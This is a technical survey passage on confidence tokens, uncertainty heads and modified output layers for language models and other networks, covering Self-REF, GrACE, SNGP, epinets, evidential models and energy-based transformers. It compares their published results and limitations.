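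### Self-REF: one token for confident, one for unconfident

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, introduced Self-REF (Self-Reflection with Error-based Feedback). Training has four steps:

1. The base model answers every question in a training set.
2. A program checks the answers, then adds a "confident" token after each right answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one.
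3. The developer keeps all the right answers and an adjustable share of the wrong ones.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the right answers and to follow every answer with the appropriate token.

If the base model said that the capital of Australia is Sydney, ordinary fine-tuning on that example would make the unconfident token more likely after "Sydney", but it would also make "Sydney" a more likely answer. Self-REF therefore masks the gradients on wrong answers, so the model learns only which confidence token should follow them. When Chuang and colleagues removed the mask in a test on elementary science questions, the results got worse for both models they tried. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025), a method for stating confidence in words, handles the same risk by limiting how many wrong answers enter the training data.

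After training, the score for an answer is

confidence = P(confident) / (P(confident) + P(unconfident))

If the model gives the confident token a probability of 0.06 and the unconfident token 0.02, the confidence is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75. The remaining 0.92, spread over the rest of the vocabulary, does not affect the result.

### Routing, rejection and transfer

Chuang and colleagues tested the score by using it to decide when a small model should pass a question to a large one. Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B answered first, and any question whose answer scored below a threshold went to Llama 3 70B. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), OpenbookQA (elementary science), GSM8K (math word problems) and MedQA (medical licensing exams).

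The table shows the share of questions each system had to pass on in order to match the accuracy of the 70B model working alone. Lower is better.

| Small model and confidence score | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, number stated in words | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, probability of "Yes" when asked if it is confident | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
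| Llama 3 8B, probability of the answer | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, probability of the answer after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B, Self-REF | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B, Self-REF | 70% | 50% | 75% | 70% |

On MMLU, passing 39% of the questions to the 70B model took roughly half the computing time per token of using it for all of them. Some of this saving came from the small models' training on each task, which the 70B model didn't have. This meant they sometimes answered correctly when it didn't. The fairest baseline is therefore the fine-tuned small model's probability for its answer. Self-REF beats that baseline by a wide margin on MMLU and MedQA, but by only five percentage points on GSM8K.

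The calibration results are harder to interpret. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, Self-REF had an ECE of 0.019, the best of the five methods, and a Brier score of 0.400, the worst. A perfectly calibrated score can't have a Brier score above 0.25, so this combination suggests that the researchers computed at least one of the measures in an unusual way. Several baselines have similarly odd pairs of values. Chuang and colleagues conclude that good calibration doesn't guarantee good routing, which is true in general because routing depends on the order of the scores. Still, the routing rates are better evidence for Self-REF than its calibration figures.

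A second experiment tested whether a low confidence score could signal that a model should decline to answer. The researchers removed the correct option from half of the questions in MMLU and OpenbookQA and treated a low score as a refusal to choose. Self-REF's training included no such questions, but with both small models it still identified more of the unanswerable questions than any baseline at the same rate of false refusals.

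Chuang and colleagues also trained Self-REF on OpenbookQA and used it on MMLU. Mistral 7B then had to pass 75% of the questions to a larger model, compared with 70% after training on MMLU itself. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose from about 40% to 70%, so the small model kept half as many questions as before, although they describe the loss as slight. Weaker answers may explain part of this, since the model also hadn't learned MMLU's subject matter during training. Both tests consist of multiple-choice questions, so the shift between them is fairly small.

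Even after training on MMLU, Llama 3 8B was most often confident but wrong in technical or rule-based subjects such as computer science, physics and jurisprudence. It was often right but unconfident in subjects that depend on context, such as European history.

### GrACE: one token with a graded target

Self-REF learns from labels that are either right or wrong. Zhang, Liu and Patras (2025), in *GrACE*, instead trained a single confidence token to match a graded target. They define confidence as the similarity between the token's embedding (the vector that represents it in the vocabulary) and the model's last hidden state at the token's position:

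c = exp(e · z) / sum of exp(e_j · z) over all tokens j

Here z is the hidden state, e is the embedding of the confidence token, and e_j is the embedding of token j. The product e · z is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The output layer uses the same calculation to choose the next token, so c is the softmax probability of the confidence token. Unlike in Self-REF, this softmax covers the whole vocabulary. When confidence is low, the model is unlikely to generate the confidence token, so an application may have to append the token and read its probability instead.

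To set the targets, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from an answer's average hidden state whether the answer was right. They scored each answer with a probe that was not trained on it, grouped answers with similar scores, and used each group's accuracy as the target for every answer in it. If 140 of the 200 answers in a group are right, all 200 get a target of 0.7, including the wrong ones.

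The training loss for an answer with target t is

loss = (t − c)² − γ log P(answer given the question)

averaged over the training set, with γ = 0.1. The first term moves the confidence toward the target. The second keeps the model close to the answers it originally gave, whether they were right or wrong. Self-REF avoids training on wrong answers because it also aims to improve the model, while GrACE tries to keep the model's behaviour the same. The second term leaves out the confidence token, since including it would push c toward 1 on every example. When the researchers included it anyway, ECE rose from 0.084 to 0.128.

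They trained on 2,000 questions and tested on 1,000, using TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The models wrote short answers without multiple-choice options. In the table, "answer probability" is adjusted for length, and "linear probe" refers to ActCab, which reads the frozen model's hidden states.

| Model and test | AUROC, answer probability | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, GrACE | ECE, GrACE | Accuracy before and after tuning |
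|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B, TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.076 | 64.4%, 64.7% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, SciQ | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.052 | 58.5%, 58.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.084 | 59.9%, 59.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, SciQ | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.055 | 57.2%, 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.059 | 78.0%, 78.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SciQ | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.082 | 62.8%, 63.5% |

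GrACE had the best AUROC and Brier score of the seven methods in all six comparisons, and the best ECE in five. The exception was Llama 2 on TriviaQA, where the linear probe did better, with an ECE of 0.052. The probe achieved this by giving most answers a confidence near 0.5, which is little help in judging any one answer. GrACE's lead over the plain answer probability was large on SciQ but very small on TriviaQA for Phi-3 and Llama 3.1.

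The linear probe's weak results are puzzling because GrACE gets its own targets from a linear probe on the same kind of hidden states. Those targets range from near 0 to near 1, with many at both ends, which would be unlikely if that probe couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The ActCab baseline may have been a poor example of its type, and a well-trained head might come much closer to GrACE.

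When Zhang and colleagues trained GrACE on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by 3.9 percentage points and its ECE rose by 3.3. Under the same test, AUROC fell by 16 points for Apricot, a separate model that predicts confidence from the text alone. Both datasets ask short factual questions, so this too is a near shift.

### Deciding how many answers to sample

Many systems improve accuracy by sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. GrACE scores each answer as soon as the model finishes it, so the system can stop sampling early. Zhang and colleagues sampled up to eight answers, stopping when one reached a confidence of 0.8. If none did, they took a vote weighted by confidence. For example, two answers of "10" with confidences of 0.3 and 0.2 would lose to one answer of "8" with a confidence of 0.7.

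| Model and test | Majority vote, 8 samples | Weighted vote, 8 samples | Early stopping | Average samples with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MathQA | 79.6% | 81.8% | 80.5% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 86.3% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MathQA | 85.0% | 88.3% | 87.7% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 89.5% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 2.5 |

Early stopping was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote in every case and used at most about half as many samples. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Llama 3.1 stopped after its first answer 80% of the time.

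A cruder score gives much of the same benefit for voting. On MathQA, weighting Llama 3.1's votes by the confidence it stated in words gave 81.1% accuracy, close to GrACE's 81.8%. Early stopping depends much more on the quality of the score. With the same threshold of 0.8 applied to stated confidence, sampling stopped after an average of 1.3 samples and accuracy fell to 73.3%, because the model was overconfident. A threshold of 0.8 doesn't guarantee 80% accuracy with GrACE either, since its ECE on MathQA was 0.18.

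In one example, Llama 3.1 had to work out how long five people would need to paint a house that ten people can paint in four days. All four of its sampled answers were correct. Three had confidences of about 0.99, while the fourth, which never wrote out the result of eight days before choosing its option, had 0.10. The score evidently depends on the written reasoning as well as the question, and 0.10 was far too low for a correct answer.

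### Before, after or instead of the answer

A token placed after the answer can attend to everything the model has written. To test whether this helps, Zhang and colleagues moved GrACE's token to just before the answer. AUROC for Llama 2 on TriviaQA fell from 0.84 to 0.56, close to chance. This result probably exaggerates how much the token's position matters, because Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) head also used only the question and reached 0.864 on TriviaQA, although with a much larger model.

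Studies of unmodified models also suggest that some evaluation happens once the answer is complete. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) replaced the hidden state at the line break right after an answer with an average one, which disrupted the confidence the model then stated. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tried to predict whether a model would endorse its earlier answer when asked to check it. Predictions based on the answer's probability and actual correctness had an AUROC of 0.77, and adding the model's stated confidence raised it to 0.87. Heads such as SAPLMA and UHead also read the finished text, so they can use the same information.

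When the confidence token comes after the answer, the model must write the full answer even if the system then discards it. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) instead puts a "refuse" or "respond" token at the start of the reply, and lets the developer choose how high the probability of "refuse" must be before the model declines.

A token can also take the place of a doubtful answer. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an "I don't know" token and continued pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's top prediction was wrong, they moved part of the training target from the correct token to the new one:

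share moved = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct token / highest probability of any token)

If the correct token has a probability of 0.2 and the most likely token has 0.5, the share is 0.3, and the correct token keeps the other 0.7. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the percentage of attempted answers that were right rose from 52.0% to 72.5%, and the model still answered 52.0% of all questions correctly. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, the percentage of attempted answers that were right rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the percentage of all questions answered correctly fell from 35.5% to 20.5%, because the model stopped giving many answers that it used to get right. A graded score after the answer avoids this loss because the model still gives the answer, and the user can decide what to do with it.

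### Tokens compared with heads

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared three ways of training a model to report confidence, using the same data. The first trained a small network on the frozen model's last layer. The second added LoRA, so that training could also change the hidden states. The third also used LoRA, but asked the model whether the answer was correct and read the confidence from the probabilities of two existing tokens standing for "no" and "yes". All three beat the untrained baselines on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, the frozen version fell behind and the token version did best. The token version also kept working when trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on open-ended ones, while the frozen version did not.

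This is the best evidence for training the model itself, but the comparison put the head at a disadvantage by having it read from the last layer. Azaria and Mitchell found that the last layer was a poor place to read correctness, so a head on a middle layer might have done better. Kapoor and colleagues found that access to a model's own internal state mattered less than one might expect. Mistral 7B, trained on Llama 2 7B's answers, was better than Llama 2 at predicting whether those answers were correct.

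Fine-tuning can also damage the model. Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, which lowered the average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108. They still used separate weights for answering and for judging. GrACE uses one set of weights for both and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every test. Those tests covered only the tasks in the training data, so a developer who adds a token to a general assistant would still need to check the assistant's other abilities.

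Confidence training can also change behaviour that it doesn't target. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) trained four reasoning models to predict their confidence at points partway through a solution. The loss covered only the confidence value, not the length of the reasoning. After training, the models wrote 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average, while their average accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less. This side effect was useful, but others may not be. Training a confidence head on a frozen model avoids such effects.

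*Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) lets a model generate a certainty score without changing its answer. The adapter switches on only after the answer is complete, when the system adds a short marker that requests the score. The model then writes a digit from 0 to 9, which stands for a certainty of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Because the original weights have already processed everything before the adapter switches on, the system can reuse the stored calculations. This made the scoring step up to 35 times faster than with an ordinary LoRA adapter.

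Ten levels are rather coarse. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GrACE's continuous score with ten tokens, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.77. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recovers a continuous value by averaging the confidence values of all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.85, or 0.79. *ConfTuner* (2025) similarly trains the probabilities of the existing number tokens from 0 to 100, so neither method needs a new token. Reinforcement learning can also train the confidence a model states in words.

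A confidence token is often easier to deploy than a head, because its score comes from the normal output layer and it works with fast implementations of attention that UHead can't use. The token suits developers who already plan to fine-tune a model for a task and need one score per answer. A head, or an adapter that switches on after the answer, is safer when the model's answers must not change. For long texts, UHead also has the advantage of scoring each claim separately, while GrACE gives one score for the whole response.

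## Replacing or extending the output layer

Confidence heads and tokens keep the output layer's usual form, with one score for each class or token. Other designs change the layer to return more than one number for each class or value, such as a prediction and a variance. Most are meant to separate the two sources of uncertainty in the coin example, noise in the data and gaps in what the model has learned, which a single probability combines.

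### A mean and a variance

A network that predicts a number, such as a temperature, can return a mean μ and a variance σ². The usual training loss for a true value y is

loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log probability of y under a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The second term penalises errors, but less heavily when the predicted variance is large. The first term stops the network from avoiding the penalty by predicting a huge variance everywhere.

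Suppose the squared error averages 4 for a certain kind of input, or errors of about two degrees. A predicted variance of 1 gives an average loss of 2.00, a variance of 4 gives 1.19, and a variance of 16 gives 1.51. Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to σ² to zero shows that the best variance is always the expected squared error.

A variance head captures mainly aleatoric uncertainty, because the network can learn the variance σ² only for inputs like those in its training data. Where the training data has many examples and the network has learned the right mean, the remaining errors come from noise, so σ² measures that noise. On an unfamiliar input the error may be far larger, but the training loss included no such inputs, so the predicted variance depends on how the network extrapolates.

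To estimate the epistemic part, developers often train an ensemble, a set of networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, used one to predict the nitrogen oxide emissions of gas turbines. Each network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, but the same outputs would work on either. The total uncertainty splits as it did for the coins:

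total variance = average predicted variance + variance of the predicted means

Each network also had a confidence head, trained to predict exp(−error/5), with the error in the original emissions units. An error of 1 unit gives a target of 0.82, and an error of 5 gives 0.37. This confidence is a rescaled error estimate, not a probability of being right, so a user has to know that the error was divided by 5 to interpret a value of 0.8.

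Only one of the 57 turbines had emissions measurements. On that turbine, keeping only the most confident 10% of predictions cut the average error from 0.202 to 0.070. On the others, the prediction intervals were several times wider, as they should be. Confidence also fell, but it did not keep falling with distance from the training data. It averaged 0.59 for the closest inputs and 0.45 at a moderate distance, then stayed between 0.46 and 0.48 out to the largest distances.

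Potts and colleagues combined these signals with a distance measure into a trust score and set its thresholds using data from the measured turbine, where 4 of 6,473 samples had low trust. About 45% of the samples from the other 56 turbines scored as highly trustworthy. They could not check these ratings because they had no emissions measurements from those turbines.

### SNGP and the argument from distance

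A more direct approach is to make uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. The best-known argument for this comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. A classifier learns label probabilities for inputs like its training data, but its training places no limits on the true probabilities elsewhere. If those could be anything, the prediction with the best worst-case Brier score on an unfamiliar input gives every class the same probability. The best overall prediction is then a mixture:

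prediction = P(familiar) × model's prediction + P(unfamiliar) × uniform prediction

Suppose a model with four classes gives one of them a probability of 0.9, and the input has an even chance of being familiar. The mixture gives that class 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.575. A model can form this mixture only if it can estimate how far an input is from its training data, which Liu and colleagues call distance awareness.

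An ordinary output layer multiplies the hidden state by a set of weights for each class, so its confidence depends on the hidden state's distance from the boundaries between classes, not from the training data. If a hidden state doubles in length, it may move far from anything seen in training, but the logits double too. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the top probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87. An ensemble may not solve this problem. As Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, an ensemble will be confident far from the data if all its members are.

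The weak point of the argument is its worst-case assumption. This assumption suits a cancer model that encounters an unknown type of cancer needing a completely different treatment, but it fits much less well when a classifier trained on trucks is given a pickup truck. Liu and colleagues accept that a non-uniform prediction makes sense in that case. Complete uncertainty far from the training data would also be excessive for large language models, because they often answer unfamiliar kinds of questions correctly.

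SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) applies the argument with two changes to the network. The first replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model that bases each prediction on similarity to the training examples. The similarity of two hidden states is exp(−distance²/2), which is 1 for identical states, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. If an input's hidden state is far from those of all the training examples, every similarity is close to 0, so the predicted logit moves towards 0 and its variance rises towards a maximum.

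An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets because it has to invert a matrix with a row for every training example. SNGP approximates it as follows:

1. The layer multiplies the hidden state by fixed random weights, adds random offsets and takes cosines, which gives 1,024 random features.
2. Trained weights turn these features into a mean logit for each class, much as in an ordinary output layer.
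3. During the last pass through the training data, the layer builds a matrix that summarises which combinations of features have occurred.
4. For a new input, the layer uses the inverse of this matrix to compute a variance, which is small if similar combinations were common in training and large if they were not.

With two classes, a mean logit m and a variance σ² combine into an adjusted logit:

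adjusted logit = m / √(1 + πσ²/8)

A mean logit of m = 3 would on its own give a probability of 95%. With a variance of 0.1, the adjusted logit is 2.94 and the probability is still 95%. With a variance of 20, the adjusted logit is 1.01 and the probability drops to 73%. The adjustment can't change which class is more likely or bring the probability all the way to 50%. But the mean logit also shrinks far from the data, and with m = 0.5 and a variance of 20, the probability is 54%.

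The second change, spectral normalisation, applies to the earlier layers. The Gaussian process measures distance between hidden states, which is useful only if unfamiliar inputs get hidden states far from those of familiar inputs. An ordinary classifier can discard information that doesn't help to separate its classes, so it may give an unfamiliar input nearly the same hidden state as a familiar one. Spectral normalisation limits this by capping how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. After every training step, the training program estimates the matrix's maximum stretch (its largest singular value) and shrinks the matrix if the estimate exceeds the cap.

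The cap works because many modern networks are built from residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. If the correction changes by at most α times the change in the input, with α below 1, the block multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, a distance could shrink to 0.02% of its original size or grow 130-fold. A very strict cap would narrow this range but also prevent the network from learning much, so Liu and colleagues aim only to preserve distances approximately.

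In work published in 2020, Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on BERT, a transformer for tasks such as text classification, using requests to a chatbot. The model learned to sort requests into 150 services, and the test also included 1,500 requests that belonged to none of them. They used PR-AUC to measure how well the model's uncertainty identified these out-of-scope requests.

| Model | ECE | PR-AUC, out-of-scope requests | Time per request |
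|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.024 | 0.757 | 10 ms |
| Ensemble of ten BERT models | 0.013 | 0.862 | 84 ms |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.037 | 0.733 | 17 ms |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.075 | 0.831 | 19 ms |
| SNGP | 0.014 | 0.880 | 17 ms |

SNGP matched the ensemble's calibration, detected out-of-scope requests slightly better, and took about a fifth of the time. Either change alone made calibration worse than in ordinary BERT, which supports the claim that SNGP needs both.

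Other researchers have had much less success with SNGP on transformers. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) tried it on a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, SNGP reached 32% accuracy, compared with 77% for the ordinary network. They state that SNGP's developers had validated it only on convolutional image networks. This overlooks the BERT results, but they also cite failures on text. In one study of named entities in Danish, SNGP was right 22% of the time, compared with 93% for an LSTM.

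Mühlematter and colleagues attribute the failure to attention. In standard attention, the model multiplies token vectors by each other, so a small change in the input can cause an arbitrarily large change in the output, and the guarantee for residual blocks doesn't apply. That explains why distances might become meaningless, but not why accuracy on the training images also stalled at around 42%. The cap may have damaged the pretrained weights. Vision transformers with two redesigned forms of attention that limit the change in output had a lower ECE than an ordinary vision transformer on photographs of skin lesions (0.053 and 0.065 against 0.139), but their accuracy was 74%, compared with 84%. Other researchers have built Gaussian processes into the attention layers themselves.

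A system can also measure the distance to stored training examples directly. In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, Schmaltz (2025) replaces the softmax with the SDM function, in which the weight of a class with logit z is

(2 + q)^(d × z)

Here q counts how many training examples in a row, starting with the nearest, the model classified correctly and gave the same label as the new input. d falls from 1 for inputs very close to the training data to 0 for inputs farther from it than any in a labelled reference set. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, an input with q = 8 and d = 0.9 gets a confidence of 98%, while one with q = 0 and d = 0.1 gets 53%. At d = 0, the function gives every class the same probability, as in the worst-case argument behind SNGP. The SDM function uses distances between hidden states without spectral normalisation, so it would miss an unfamiliar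 input whose hidden state is close to those of training examples.

### Epinets and ensembles

Disagreement between networks is the other main signal of epistemic uncertainty, but a large ensemble multiplies the computation needed to run a model. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the epinet, a small network attached to an ordinary one, as a source of disagreement that needs less computation.

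Some people see a certain drawing as a rabbit, and others see it as a duck. If a model predicts a probability of 0.5 that someone will say "rabbit", people may really be divided, or the model may lack training data. Having the model predict two people's answers together can distinguish these cases. If people are divided, the first person's answer gives no information about the second's, but if everyone sees the same animal, the first answer determines the second. Similarly, the chance of two heads in a row is 1/4 for a fair coin and 1/3 for a coin of unknown bias, if every bias is equally likely.

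An epinet makes such joint predictions possible by adding a random input z, called the epistemic index:

output(x, z) = base network(x) + learned part(features, z) + prior part(features, z)

The features are hidden states from the base network, and z is a short list of random numbers. The prior part is a small network with fixed random weights, so at first the output varies with z on every input. Training then adjusts the learned part so that the whole output fits the data for every likely z. On familiar inputs, the learned part must therefore cancel most of the variation that conflicts with the data. Training doesn't require this on unfamiliar inputs, so the variation remains there.

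A stop-gradient between the base network's features and the epinet prevents the epinet's training signal from changing those features. Osband and colleagues found that this gave good results on new data more reliably.

To measure uncertainty, the system runs the base network once and the epinet once for each of several values of z. If three values of z give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average prediction is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. The epistemic part is the variance between the three predictions, which is 0.107. The remaining 0.143 is the average variance within them. If all three values of z gave 0.5, the epistemic part would be 0.

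On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a convolutional network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, using fewer parameters than two members of the ensemble. But its predictions for single images were hardly better than without the epinet. The epinet helps identify which predictions more data could change, which is useful for choosing what to learn next but doesn't by itself make the confidence in one answer more accurate.

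The main language-model result is also about learning. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. At each step they took a batch of unlabelled examples and obtained labels for those whose predictions varied most with z. With half the labels, BERT matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset. Selecting examples by the entropy of the ordinary probabilities helped less, probably because it also picks inherently ambiguous examples. Ensembles worked about as well as the epinet but took more computation.

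These savings are good evidence that an epinet's disagreement reflects what BERT had not yet learned. Osband and colleagues contrast the epinet with the P(IK) head, which estimates whether a model will answer correctly but doesn't separate ignorance from ambiguity. They did not test whether disagreement identifies wrong answers after training, which users need a confidence output to do.

Mühlematter and colleagues compared an epinet with ensembles on their vision transformer. Their main proposal is a LoRA ensemble, whose 16 members share one frozen network and differ only in their LoRA adapters. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a CIFAR-100 image gets higher confidence than an image from another dataset. The other datasets are CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs in different classes, and SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers.

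| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.6% | 0.145 | 0.756 | 0.764 |
| Single network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.800 | 0.859 |
| Epinet | 79.7% | 0.128 | 0.774 | 0.786 |
| Ensemble of 16 networks | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.790 | 0.748 |
| LoRA ensemble of 16 | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.821 | 0.899 |

The ordinary ensemble was no better than a single network at recognising house numbers as unfamiliar, which fits the warning that an ensemble can inherit its members' confidence. A single network with LoRA beat the ordinary ensemble on every measure except accuracy, where they were nearly equal. Restricting what fine-tuning could change therefore improved calibration more than averaging 16 fully trained networks did. The LoRA ensemble needed about a fourteenth as many parameters as the ordinary one, but it still had to run once per member.

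The comparison is a little unfair to the epinet because the researchers measured confidence by the highest class probability instead of by disagreement between values of z, the signal an epinet is meant to provide. They also used 16 small epinets instead of one. The results still show that adding an epinet is no substitute for calibrating the ordinary probabilities.

### Dirichlet outputs and their critics

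A third way to represent epistemic uncertainty is to predict a distribution over probabilities in a single pass. Evidential models do this with a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α for each class. The predicted probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of all the αs. This sum, called the total concentration, acts like a count of observations. For example, parameters of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict 0.5 for a coin, but (1, 1) represents a coin that has never been tossed, while (50, 50) represents one that has been tossed many times with balanced results. The epistemic variance is 1/12 for (1, 1) and about 0.0025 for (50, 50).

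The total of the Dirichlet parameters is hard to train because the data contain only a label for each example, not the right amount of uncertainty. The developer therefore has to choose a target. A common choice is a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are a large value ν for the correct class and 1 for every other class. The loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the gap between the target and the model's output, and its value depends on which distribution comes first.

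Suppose the training data contain unlimited examples of a question with two possible labels, each correct half the time. More data would teach the model nothing, so its epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero. With ν = 10,000, one direction of the divergence is lowest at a total concentration of 10,001, both for this question and for one that always has the same label. The other direction is lowest at 10,001 for the question with a fixed label but at only about 0.2 for the evenly divided one. That low total would wrongly indicate almost complete ignorance, when the labels are just noisy. In both cases the result depends on the label frequencies and the developer's choice of ν, not on the number of training examples.

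Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the losses proposed for evidential models give no incentive to represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, brought many evidential losses into one framework and showed that the learned epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data. They accept that evidential models can help detect unfamiliar inputs, but regard the output as a detection score, not a measure of what the model has yet to learn.

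Developers of evidential models have mostly responded by changing the method. Some include unfamiliar examples in training with a low target concentration, which requires guessing what kinds of unfamiliar input the model will receive. Others relax the fixed value of 1 for the incorrect classes, or lower the concentration where training examples were sparse. This last change adds the distance information that the loss lacks, making evidential models more like SNGP.

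Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, convert an existing model without retraining it. A small network reads the frozen model's last hidden state and returns a distribution over a positive scaling factor A. The system draws several values of A, multiplies the logits by each, and turns the results into Dirichlet parameters:

α = softplus(A × logit) + b

The softplus function, log(1 + exp(x)), keeps the parameters positive, and b is a learned constant. With logits of 4 and 1 and b = 1, a factor of 1 gives parameters of 5.0 and 2.3, while a factor of 3 gives 13.0 and 4.0. The total rises from 7.3 to 17.0 and the top probability from 0.68 to 0.76. A single factor for all classes preserves the order of the logits, so the model's answers stay the same.

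They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with two sets of multiple-choice questions, RACE (reading comprehension) and OpenbookQA. The unfamiliar questions came from the mathematics, computer science and health parts of MMLU. The table gives PR-AUC as a percentage, first for identifying correct answers and then for distinguishing familiar questions from MMLU questions. Mutual information, computed from the Dirichlet distribution, measures epistemic uncertainty.

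| Signal | RACE, correct answers | RACE against MMLU | OpenbookQA, correct answers | OpenbookQA against MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, ordinary fine-tuning | 97.1 | 96.0 | 96.9 | 89.8 |
| Top probability, converted model | 97.6 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| Mutual information, converted model | not reported | 94.5 | not reported | 89.8 |

The conversion gave small improvements, but they came from the ordinary top probability. Mutual information, which is supposed to signal unfamiliar questions, was no better at detecting them than the top probability of a model without a Dirichlet output, and on RACE it was worse. The critics would expect this. The gains in identifying correct answers are also modest partly because the models answered nearly 90% of these questions correctly, so even a random ordering would score close to 90.

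Chun and colleagues left unfamiliar examples out of the training loss because including them would have required an outside dataset or a separate model of the data. Their method rescales a model's probabilities for each question and takes little computation. The objection that the concentration reflects the training target still applies, and developers who use the method should treat the total concentration as a raw score to check against labelled errors.

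### Energy-based transformers

An energy-based transformer changes the output more radically. It takes a context together with a candidate prediction and returns one number, the energy, which is low when the two fit together well. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, trained such models on text, video and images. To predict the next token, the system starts with a random distribution over the vocabulary and improves it in small steps:

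new prediction = old prediction − step size × gradient of the energy

Training compares the final prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network so that the steps producing the prediction lead to that token. Each prediction comes with an energy value, which could serve as a confidence output without requiring correctness labels.

Energies are harder to interpret than probabilities. In this framework, the probability of a prediction is proportional to exp(−energy), so for the same context, a candidate whose energy is 2 lower than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. But the constant needed to convert these values into probabilities varies by context and is impractical to compute. The same energy can therefore mean different levels of confidence for different questions. To use a single threshold, a user would first have to calibrate the energies on labelled answers.

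The evidence about uncertainty in text consists of a few example sentences. Easy tokens such as "the" and "but" had low energies that settled quickly, while "quick", "brown" and "problem" had higher energies that settled more slowly. This shows that energy reflects how hard a token is to predict, as an ordinary model's token probabilities do. Many words can follow "the", so a high energy for "quick" is weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge. Gladstone and colleagues report neither a calibration error for these energies nor a test of whether they separate right answers from wrong ones.

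More encouragingly, energy can evidently rank candidate predictions for the same context to some extent. When the system generated five candidates for a token and kept the one with the lowest energy, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) fell by 10% to 14% in the models trained longest, compared with 4% to 8% earlier in training.

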